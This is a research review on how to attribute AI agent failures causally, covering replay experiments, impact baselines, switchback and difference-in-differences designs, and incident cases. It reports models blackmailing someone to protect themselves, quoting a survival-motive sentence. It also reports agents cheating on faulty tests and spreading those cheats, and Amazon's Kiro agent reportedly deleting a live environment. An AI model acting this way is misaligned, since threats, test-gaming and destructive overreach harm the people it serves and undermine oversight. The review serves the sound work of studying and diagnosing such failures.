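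This is harder in real runs, because a run of 20 steps has about a million combinations of held and redrawn steps. Shah's tool samples random orders instead of trying them all, but 50 orders with ten runs per combination would still take about 10,000 runs. Some combinations also make little sense. For example, if the policy agent refuses the refund when we redraw its step, but we hold the payments agent to its original action, the shop sends £400 that nobody approved.

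*VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around a model, reports that real agents failed in 81.0% of runs when two faults were injected at once, more than with either fault alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that the faults interacted, because two independent faults that each made half of all runs fail would together make 75% fail.

### Trying a correction

Another way to re-run an agent is to replace its action with a better one instead of letting it choose again. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for teams of agents led by an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and instructs the others. A language model reads the log, suggests which step was at fault and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. The system then restores a checkpoint, applies the edit and runs forward three times.

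Ma and colleagues count the diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the new instruction in at least two runs but make little progress. In one refuted case, the model had blamed the web-browsing agent for not finding a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again achieved nothing.

On the two harder sets of tasks, 15–16% of diagnoses were validated, 14–21% were refuted and 58–67% were inconclusive. The inconclusive results were often due to agents being unable to carry out the edit. In one case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. When the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three inconclusive cases became solvable. An edit that fails is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis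 unless someone checks that the agent carried it out.

A successful edit can also be misleading, because the run might have succeeded without it. Between 18% and 28% of DoVer's edited runs succeeded, but some might have done so from the same checkpoint with no edit. Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. For each proposed correction, they run the agent forward five times with the new action and five times with the original action at the same step. They call the second set a placebo and score the correction by the difference in success rates.

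Canale and Soulis tested agents that handle refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated shop. When they replayed the agent's own action at a random step of a failed run, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. They had chosen failures that the agent tended to repeat, with success rates of at most 20% when it restarted from its first irreversible action. The chance of a lucky recovery evidently depends on where the run restarts, so a placebo has to start from the same step as the correction.

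The diagnosing models disagreed most about a run in which a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries and the agent's final email was missing or incomplete.

| Correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up an order first (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

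The change at step 42 did harm, since the agent would often have recovered if left alone. The other two corrections, made nine steps apart, both worked. Canale and Soulis accept that a successful repair doesn't identify where a failure began, and say that a study of why agents fail would also need labels. With five runs per arm, the result in any one row could also owe a lot to chance.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points over 62 failures, but no difference between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Guessing the last step does well on some labelled benchmarks but did badly here. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step cut its gain from 45.2 points to 28.1.

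Other methods use corrections with weaker controls. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three corrections at each step and holds the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of three would succeed about 27% of the time. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, but it executed the corrected run only on programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted the outcome, so those repairs still rely on the kind of guess that re-running was meant to replace.

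*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the correction to revise the diagnosis. The method selects a step as the possible error, replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis, and treats a change from failure to success as evidence about where the error was. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the patch is a repair message added to the recorded conversation, and Lin and colleagues also tried placebo messages and messages at the wrong step. Testing messages at the wrong step is valuable because a helpful hint may make a run succeed wherever it appears.

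Luan and colleagues had no such control for their own method, which intervenes at a suspicious step with advice suited to the symptom. The method repaired 20.2% of failures, compared with 3.7% for interventions at random steps without the advice. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right step.

### Changing what the agent remembers

People often attribute an agent's failure to something earlier in its history, such as a mistake it kept building on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such a claim needs an experiment in which the agent continues from the same restored situation with a different history. They distinguish four kinds of edit to the history.

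| Edit | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Earlier errors become correct | Whether seeing its own errors changed the agent's behaviour |
| Re-attributed | The same words appear under another source | Whether it matters who seems to have written them |
| Placebo | Harmless text of the same length replaces the history | Whether a long history is enough to cause trouble |
| Injected error | A false or outdated value appears where there was none | Whether such an error is enough to cause the failure |

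Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on repeated social dilemmas in which replacing rounds in the record with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studies ordinary conversations by changing one of the model's earlier replies and then replaying the user's later messages as recorded. This isolates the model's response to its own words, but a real user might have answered the changed reply differently.

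Editing the transcript doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the coding agent writes a wrong database address into the configuration file at 14:00, and an investigator restores the whole system to 14:10 to find out whether that mistake led to later ones. If the investigator corrects the address only in the transcript, the file still contains the wrong one. The comparison then measures only how the agent's record of the address affects its later steps. The edit also creates a situation that would be unlikely to arise by itself, in which the transcript contradicts the file. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart from before 14:00 or correct both the file and the transcript.

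Such an edit may miss a substantial part. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents repair a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from a version with the earlier bugs correctly fixed, but only 36.5% when they started from their own earlier repairs.

### Did the replay restore the same situation?

All of these experiments assume that the restored copy matches the original, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the usual check can miss a difference. They saved 24 situations in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the agent with a fixed script so that a model's random choices could not affect the result. Before continuing, they confirmed that each restored copy had the same hash as the original. A hash is a short code computed from the saved data, and it changes if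 the data change.

| Comparison | Differed, 5% tool failures | Differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the random stream's position restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The program decided which tool calls would fail by reading from a long sequence of random numbers. The live run had used part of the sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record how much, so every restored copy started again from the beginning. The copies matched one another exactly but differed from the run they were meant to reproduce. Repeating the recorded actions from the start, instead of loading a snapshot, also removed every difference.

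How much this matters depends on the question. Working out what would have happened in that very run requires the same random numbers. Estimating a failure rate requires only fair draws, made separately for each continuation. An engineer who mistook those five copies for five independent runs would have counted one sequence of tool failures five times and calculated a confidence interval that was far too narrow.

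None of the differences changed the final grade, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Checking only the final results would have missed the problem. A real agent might give up or try something else after a failed call, and nobody has measured how often that would change the outcome. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a database by copying its file back, and the software silently kept using the old version in memory.

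Some tools do check their replays. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and confirm that every result matches exactly before they change anything. Luan and colleagues feed the recorded replies back to the agents and stop if a request differs from the recorded one. In their tests, replaying up to the faulty step reproduced the same failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a complete rerun. The advantage grew to about 26 percentage points when the replay could reuse at least nine steps. After the restored part, outside services can still respond differently than they did in the original run. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but refused the replayed one because it had received too many requests.

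Models hosted by another company add their own variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to such a model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable replies was identical. On a system they controlled, all 34 replies were identical. Four replies is a very small sample, but Shah also warns that hosted models vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. Shah therefore proposes reporting how often a replay reproduces the original actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that *Causal Agent Replay* does not itself report this figure.

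### Does a stated reason affect the action?

Replay can also test an agent's explanation of its own action. If a model writes a reason and then acts, a researcher can go back to just before the reason, let the model write something else, and see whether the action changes.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed this method on mathematics problems. For each sentence in a model's reasoning, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They defined the sentence's importance as the difference between the two distributions of final answers.

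Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. The researchers also tried interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer, as Yu and colleagues do to measure how much of the reasoning matters, and this made calculations look most important. The two results are compatible because a model forced to answer before it has done a calculation will often be wrong, but if allowed to continue, it will usually do the calculation anyway once its plan requires it. The study covered 20 solutions by one 14-billion-parameter model, all to problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A sentence could do little to change the outcome on problems where that outcome was more certain.

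In October 2025, some of the same researchers applied the method to a scenario in which models threaten to reveal a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. Some contained sentences that read like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

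Removing such a sentence once is not enough, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and compared outcomes only in those runs. Statements about survival were the easiest kind to remove, usually within one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models blackmailed someone. The measured difference was 0.001 to 0.003, on a scale where a shift from 50% to 53% would be about 0.002. Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail had more influence.

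This is good evidence that writing the sentence had little effect, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, since the threat remained in the scenario and could have influenced the model without being mentioned. Testing the motive would require removing the threat. Part of the larger effect of planning sentences also comes from the method itself, because a run in which no plan for blackmail ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to drop the plan.

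Macar and colleagues also found that the source of a replacement matters. Sentences discouraging blackmail usually had little effect when the researchers or other models wrote them. Sentences expressing similar ideas that the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. If this holds for agents in general, a failed handwritten correction may show only that unfamiliar text had little effect on the model.

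The reasoning can also transmit the influence of information that isn't stated in it. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions after a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers chose 40 cases in which the hint suggested a wrong answer and the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of the reasoning into a new prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so a reader couldn't 
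attribute it to any single sentence.

### What re-running costs and where it stops

Estimating a failure rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs. Testing every step of a 60-step run would therefore take 6,000 continuations, or 500 if a transcript judge had first narrowed the steps to five. An engineer looking for the latest step with a clear effect can also start at the last step and work backwards until they find it. Late steps have the shortest continuations, so testing them takes the least computation.

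*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which deals with how agents manage long contexts, replays only the decision at the point in question. It avoids complete reruns partly because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Replaying one decision takes little compute and shows whether the change improves that decision, but not whether the better decision would have made the run succeed. Sharing random numbers between the two versions, as some training methods do, would reduce the unrelated differences, but Shah considers this hard once the two conversations have diverged.

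The computation needed to re-run agents has also limited the evidence so far. Canale and Soulis used small models as the failing agents because continuing runs with a frontier model would have taken ten to 100 times as much computation per correction. When they tried a stronger small model, it produced only three repeated failures in 210 attempts at 70 tasks. On replay, the model recovered from each of them at least 60% of the time, so there was no stable failure to diagnose. When more capable agents fail, the cause may more often be bad luck that no single step explains, though results from one model on one kind of task can't establish that.

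Shah validated *Causal Agent Replay* on two artificial models whose structures Shah had chosen. Such tests are necessary because the right answer is known only in models like these. They show that the arithmetic works, but not how accurate the method is for a real agent whose steps depend on one another in unknown ways. The later replay studies used real agents and found repairs that worked, but nobody has yet compared the latest-step rule or the Shapley estimates with known causes in such runs.

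Irreversible actions are the hardest limit. Testing whether step 5 mattered by re-running the agent 50 times with real tools could send a customer another £400 each time, so Shah's demonstrations use stand-ins for the tools. A stand-in can return recorded replies as long as the agent makes the recorded requests. If the agent does something new, there is no recorded reply to return. A simulated shop can calculate one, but for a bank, a live website or a customer's next email, someone has to guess, and which step appears to matter then depends partly on that guess.

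## What can be established when the run cannot be repeated?

When replay is impossible, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent's action. Nobody observed this baseline, so the investigator must either reason about it or find something similar that did happen.

### What would have happened anyway?

Much of the thinking about baselines comes from research on a different problem. In the 2010s, researchers wanted to train agents to do a task without disturbing things that the designers had forgotten to mention, such as a vase standing in the way. One proposal was to subtract a penalty for the agent's impact on its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as:

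r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1))

The first term is the reward for the task. In the second, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to get to other states:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

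N is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are 100 states and an action puts 20 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty depends heavily on the choice of s′.

| Baseline | s′_t | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s_0 | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | s_t^(0) | The world now, had the agent done nothing from the start |
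| Stepwise inaction | s_t^(t−1) | The world now, had the agent done nothing instead of its last action |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in tiny simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state cannot be reached again. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability penalised the agent when the customer ate, so it learned to take the sushi off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone, because the customer eats in the imagined world too.

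A company makes the same mistake if it compares its server today with the server on the day before the agent arrived. It then attributes the effects of growing traffic, expired certificates and other people's updates to the agent. An agent trained on that comparison would also have a reason to block other people's updates.

Using inaction as the baseline also causes problems. In a second world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removed this incentive because it penalises each change only once.

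But a stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both versions of the world forward with the agent doing nothing, and compare what follows. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a drawback of this method. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind would knock over a vase indoors if the door stayed open. The agent is penalized for opening the door whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no incentive to close it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) treats this as a general tension between counting delayed effects and removing the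 incentive to undo them.

Doing nothing may also be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving along a winding road would crash if it stopped acting at any moment, so compared with inaction it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is unsafe, because its purpose is to filter out outcomes the agent did not cause. This is reasonable for an agent that stands by while something breaks, but works less well for one whose job is to renew a security certificate. If the agent botches the renewal and the service fails, the agent looks blameless, because the service would also have failed with no renewal at all. It would not look blameless if compared with the engineer who used to do the job.

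Because the choice of no-action alternative matters this much, it should be made before the incident. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, specifies the alternative in a contract so that the operator cannot pick a flattering one afterwards.

Some recent tests don't require imagining what would have happened without the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program replayed only the agent's own successful changes from a fixed starting state and compared each with a list of what the user had authorised. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change. Other people's changes cannot count against the agent, but the score measures only whether the agent's changes were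 authorised, not whether any harm followed.

On a live system the consequences matter, but they often can't be predicted in detail. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a very different state from inaction. One extra request to a busy server may reorder thousands of later ones, nearly always harmlessly. Comparing error rates with and without the agent is more practical, although it can't show what caused the failure at 14:04.

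### Switching the agent off at random

The most reliable way to compare rates is to randomize when the agent runs. In this design, which statisticians call a switchback experiment, the company divides the coming weeks into blocks of time and randomly chooses the blocks in which the agent is on. Confounders such as load then even out, on average, between the "on" and "off" blocks.

A long log can make such an experiment look more informative than it is. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that these experiments may have many observations but few independent assignments. Suppose the agent runs on three of six days. There are 20 ways to choose three days from six, so even if the three days with the agent have the most errors, chance would produce that result one time in 20. Logging a million events a day doesn't change this. Running the agent on six of 12 days does,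 because there are 924 ways to choose those days and the probability falls to about 0.1%.

The comparison also assumes that the agent's effects stop when the agent does, or within a known time. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of such "carryover" to the statistician William Cochran in 1939. Suppose a service has 20 errors per block without the agent, and running the agent adds four errors in that block and two in the next. Running it all the time would add six errors per block. If a coin toss decides whether the agent runs in each block, half of all blocks follow one in which it ran, so carryover adds an average of one error to both "on" and "off" blocks. The company would count an average of 25 errors in "on" blocks and 21 in "off" blocks, a difference of four, and would miss a third of the harm.

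Longer blocks reduce the overlap but leave fewer draws. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) finds that, in the setting it analyses, the best compromise is to draw again about once per carryover period, with a first and last block twice that length. If effects last two hours, the company should draw about every two hours, no matter how often it logs errors. No block length helps with permanent damage, because a backup that the agent deletes on Monday is still missing on Tuesday when the agent is off.

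People can also bias the experiment. Engineers who know that the agent will be off tomorrow may save their risky changes for the day it returns, and any resulting errors then count against the agent. METR (2026), a research organisation, had a similar problem when it measured how AI affects programmers' speed by allowing AI on some tasks and not on others, because some developers and tasks dropped out of the comparison. Among returning developers, METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, but it thought the benefit could be much larger for the missing developers and tasks.

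### Comparing with a system that has no agent

A company that cannot switch its agent off, or that asks about the agent's effect only afterward, may still have a similar service that never had an agent. Suppose the two services log these average numbers of errors per day.

| | Before the agent arrived | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service with the agent | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Similar service without it | 18 | 27 | +9 |

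Errors rose by 12 a day in the service with the agent and by nine a day in the one without it, so the agent's estimated effect is 12 − 9 = 3 extra errors a day. Anyone who looks only at the first row will attribute all 12 to the agent. Subtracting one change from the other is called difference in differences. It removes any fixed gap between the services, such as the two extra errors the first one had from the start, and any change that affected both equally.

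This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent both services would have changed by the same amount. But the company may have given the agent to the service it expected to grow fastest. If errors there would have risen by 12 anyway, the agent had no effect on them. The comparison can also understate the agent's effect if the agent affects the comparison service. If it overloads a database that both services use and causes four of the nine extra errors in the second row, the true effect on the first service is 12 − 5 = 7.

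The estimate also depends on whether the change is measured in errors or percentages. Errors on the second service rose by 50%. If errors on the first would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, they would have reached 30 a day, and the effect is two errors a day instead of three. If each figure is an average over 30 days and errors occur independently, the 95% interval for the estimate of three runs from about −0.5 to 6.5. Real errors come in clusters, so the true uncertainty is larger.

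Studies of coding agents show why a comparison group is necessary. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted 151 code contributions to four projects in the months before they adopted the agent OpenHands and 752 in the months after, almost five times as many. The study rightly warns against reading its before-and-after tables as effect sizes, since developers may adopt an agent just as they begin a burst of work.

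*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) matched each adopting project with up to three others with the same main language and a similar history of activity. It also compared projects that adopted an agent earlier with those that adopted one later. Matching on past activity makes it more plausible that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the agent, but it cannot rule out the effect of another change made around the time of adoption. If a team introduces an agent and stricter code review in the same month, its results will show the combined effect of both. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) acknowledges that other engineering practices may still confound its results.

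### When an outage does the switching

Sometimes an outside event switches agents off, or a rule makes them available in one place first. Researchers call this a natural experiment if the event is close enough to random. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access gives a cleaner estimate than gradual adoption, because people choose when to adopt a tool and their reasons may also affect the results.

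*AI and jobs* (2025) reports a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which found that less experienced developers produced more and better work during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. The finding doesn't show how they would have fared if ChatGPT had never existed, because people who lose a tool have already adapted to it.

A staged rollout can also provide a comparison group. The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison and measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Comparing users with non-users would have mixed the tool's effect with any differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't.

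When an outage changes how much an agent does without stopping it altogether, one divides the change in errors by the change in activity. Suppose an outage at the model's provider cuts the agent's active time from 80% to 20%, and errors fall by 1.8 a day. The estimated effect of an agent that is always active is then:

1.8/(0.8 − 0.2) = 3 errors a day

The outage must affect errors only through the agent, and its timing must be unrelated to other causes of errors. If the provider goes down whenever demand is high everywhere, outages will coincide with the company's own busy hours, when errors are more common, and the agent's absence will look harmful. If the same outage takes down a payment processor, the investigator will credit the agent with preventing failures it had nothing to do with.

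*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to study how students' use of language models affected their grades. It measured how many seconds of outage fell between a student's first and last attempt at a question. Students who struggle take longer and so encounter more outages. The analysis therefore has to account for working time before it can treat the overlap as chance.

### Would the method blame an innocent agent?

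An investigator can test a suspicious pattern by estimating how often it would appear by chance. One way is to shift the agent's log in time against the incident log by a random amount, moving entries that run off the end back to the beginning. The shifted log keeps the agent's timing patterns, such as bursts and pauses, but loses any real link with the incidents. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes tests of this kind for questions such as whether two neurons fire together.

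Suppose 14 of 20 incidents followed an agent action within five minutes. The investigator shifts the log 999 times and finds 14 or more such matches in five of the shifted versions. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026), which uses a similar test, gives the formula:

p = (1 + number of shifts that match at least as well)/(number of shifts + 1)

The p-value here is 6/1,000, or 0.6%, so chance alignment is a poor explanation. If an agent acted at random about once a minute, its actions might precede all 20 incidents, but they would also do so in about 87% of its shifted logs.

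Very small shifts leave the logs almost aligned, so *Measuring the Arrow of Time* excludes shifts of fewer than 30 time steps. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) notes that a short record of slowly changing activity may not contain enough usable shifts. If an agent works in two-hour bursts, its log must therefore cover many days to provide enough of them.

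The test also needs series whose general behaviour stays the same over time, a condition that *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) states. If the agent is most active and incidents are most common during office hours, a 12-hour shift moves the agent's working day into the night and removes matches produced by the daily routine. The real log then shows more matches than the shifted one even if the agent caused none of the incidents. Shifting by whole days preserves the routine, but a 30-day log allows only 29 such shifts, so p cannot fall below 1/30, or 3.3%. A one-day surge in traffic that triggers both the agent's activity and the failures would still produce a false positive.

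The other check applies the same analysis to a negative control, an outcome that the agent could not have affected. For example, the company's payroll system might run on a network the agent cannot reach. If payroll errors also appear to rise by three a day because of the agent, the comparison is flawed.

An outcome from before the agent arrived can also serve as a negative control. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studied projects that adopted the coding agent Claude Code, then repeated the analysis with adoption dates set a year too early. The estimated effects were close to zero on every outcome, as they should have been. The paper acknowledges that this test cannot establish why projects adopted the agent when they did. A negative control reveals only the biases it shares with the main comparison. It can also lead investigators to wrongly rule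 out the agent's influence if the "unreachable" system turns out to use the same database, because a real effect then looks like a flaw in the method.

### Did one agent influence another?

Agents that behave alike may have copied one another, but they may also run the same model, follow the same prompt or respond to the same event. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to distinguish coordination from chance synchrony in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number, and the sum must match a hidden target. They cannot see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten lower their guesses after learning that the total was too high, their guesses change together without coordination, and the total may swing back and forth past the target.

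Riedl randomised the prompt, running 200 groups with each of three versions. One gave only the rules, another added a personality, and the last also told agents to think about what the others might do. Riedl then looked for synergy, which is information about the agents' next guesses that comes only from considering two agents together. If two coins are tossed, for example, you have to see both to know whether they match.

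To find out how much synergy arises without coordination, Riedl shuffled guesses between agents, scrambled their timing, and built simple agents that followed the feedback and ignored one another. A stricter version of the test sorted guesses into three size categories instead of two and used the simple agents as the baseline. In that version, only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). But when Riedl kept the three categories and only removed steady trends over time, instead of using the simple agents as the baseline, those groups showed no significant synergy (p = 0.991) and the other two kinds did. Riedl considers the simple agents the better baseline, which is reasonable, but the finding is fragile because it reverses when the baseline changes. Overall success in the game also did not differ significantly between the prompts.

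Agents that can read each other's work can influence each other much more directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code specially to pass it, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

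The best-known result comes from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Nobody randomised that comparison. Apart from the planted cheater, the neighbours decided for themselves whether to cheat, and whatever led some of them to cheat may also have led the agent to cheat. The problem itself could be a confounder, because all 3,055 agents on a second problem followed the rule. If the 2% includes them, part of the gap comes from which problem the agents had. In a separate experiment, none of the agents who saw an empty record cheated, but 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, even though they had no cheat to copy.

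Better evidence of influence comes from what Vaid changed on purpose.

| Possible source of cheating | What Vaid changed | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | Whether agents with no teammates' work in view read that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 6% without the sentence, 44% with it |
| A teammate's example | Whether the shared record contained one accepted cheat | 44% without, 96% with |
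| Shared training | Which model saw an accepted cheat | GPT-5.6 Luna 96%, Claude Opus 5.5 0% |

The first row compares agents in teams with agents working alone, so the sentence is not the only difference between them. The second row is more convincing, and the same change raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Vaid's main text does not describe random assignment to these conditions. This would be a serious weakness in a study of people, but sessions of one model start out identical apart from chance, and Vaid used the same problems in each condition.

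An accepted cheat shows agents a method that works and suggests that it is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid kept the cheat but added a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents still used the method.

Vaid also chose whether the honest agents planted in each network posted warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in those without. The published counts imply only about four networks of each kind, and agents within a network influence one another, so this result is less certain than it would be if the hundreds of agents were independent.

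### Human or agent on Moltbook?

Outside the laboratory, the influence may come from a person. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous when its agents seemed to found a religion and turn against humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from posting times whether people were behind it. The agents' software woke them on a schedule, initially every four hours or more, so Li expected agents acting alone to post at regular intervals and human prompting to break the rhythm. The measure was the coefficient of variation:

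CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts/average gap

Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (CoV below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (CoV above 1.0).

However, the schedule changed during the study. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that on 5 February Moltbook's shared instructions changed from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for five days on each schedule would have a CoV of about 1.24. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though no person had intervened.

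Li's main support for the method is a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline, and owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first, with 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours showing irregular posting patterns. But the same paper says that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did, and both orders cannot confirm the method. The paper also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although its start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. And if every agent needed its owner to log it in, the order of return shows which owners were paying attention rather than who wrote the posts.

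Li also found that none of six viral themes, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Only four of the agents that started them had a usable classification. Four agents picked at random from all those classified would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous agent, so this finding adds little evidence.

Four accounts that wrote 32% of the collected comments look more suspicious. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li concluded that one person controlled them all. But independent programs that watch for new posts would also comment close together. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than usual, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator. Comparing their gaps with those between unrelated accounts that respond just as quickly to new posts would show how much of the synchrony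 requires a common controller to explain it.

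## How much evidence is needed before an AI is blamed for an incident?

Switchback experiments and shifted logs need weeks of data, and the company that had the incident usually owns that data. People reach public verdicts much sooner. In 2026, reporters or officials linked AI to outages at Amazon and to a week of failures across the United States, and in each case the organisations concerned named a different cause.

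### Kiro and the deleted environment

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes, uses and sells, had interrupted part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran.

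Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the failure. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", and that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

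The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, and the service would otherwise have stayed up, then the deletion caused the outage. The permissions also caused it if narrower ones would have blocked the deletion, so finding a human mistake does not rule out the agent's action as a cause. "Not AI" is therefore a better answer to who should have prevented the outage than to whether Kiro's action led to it.

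Calling the AI's involvement a "coincidence" is a different claim, that an AI tool was no more likely to do this than anything else the engineer might have used. That would be persuasive if the tool merely happened to be in use. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, and with so many people using it, Kiro will be running shortly before many outages, whatever causes them. But the defence doesn't fit the account in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, in which Kiro was working autonomously, ran into a problem and chose deletion as the remedy.

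Testing Amazon's claim would require comparing rates. Suppose engineers with excessive permissions wrongly delete a live environment once in 10,000 repairs, and Kiro, with the same permissions, does so once in 500. Manual action could then indeed cause the same thing, but Kiro would make 20 times as many such deletions as engineers given the same repairs. Amazon's statement doesn't include these rates, and one outage is very little evidence for estimating them. A single deletion in 1,000 repairs would be consistent with a true rate between about one in 40,000 and one in 180.

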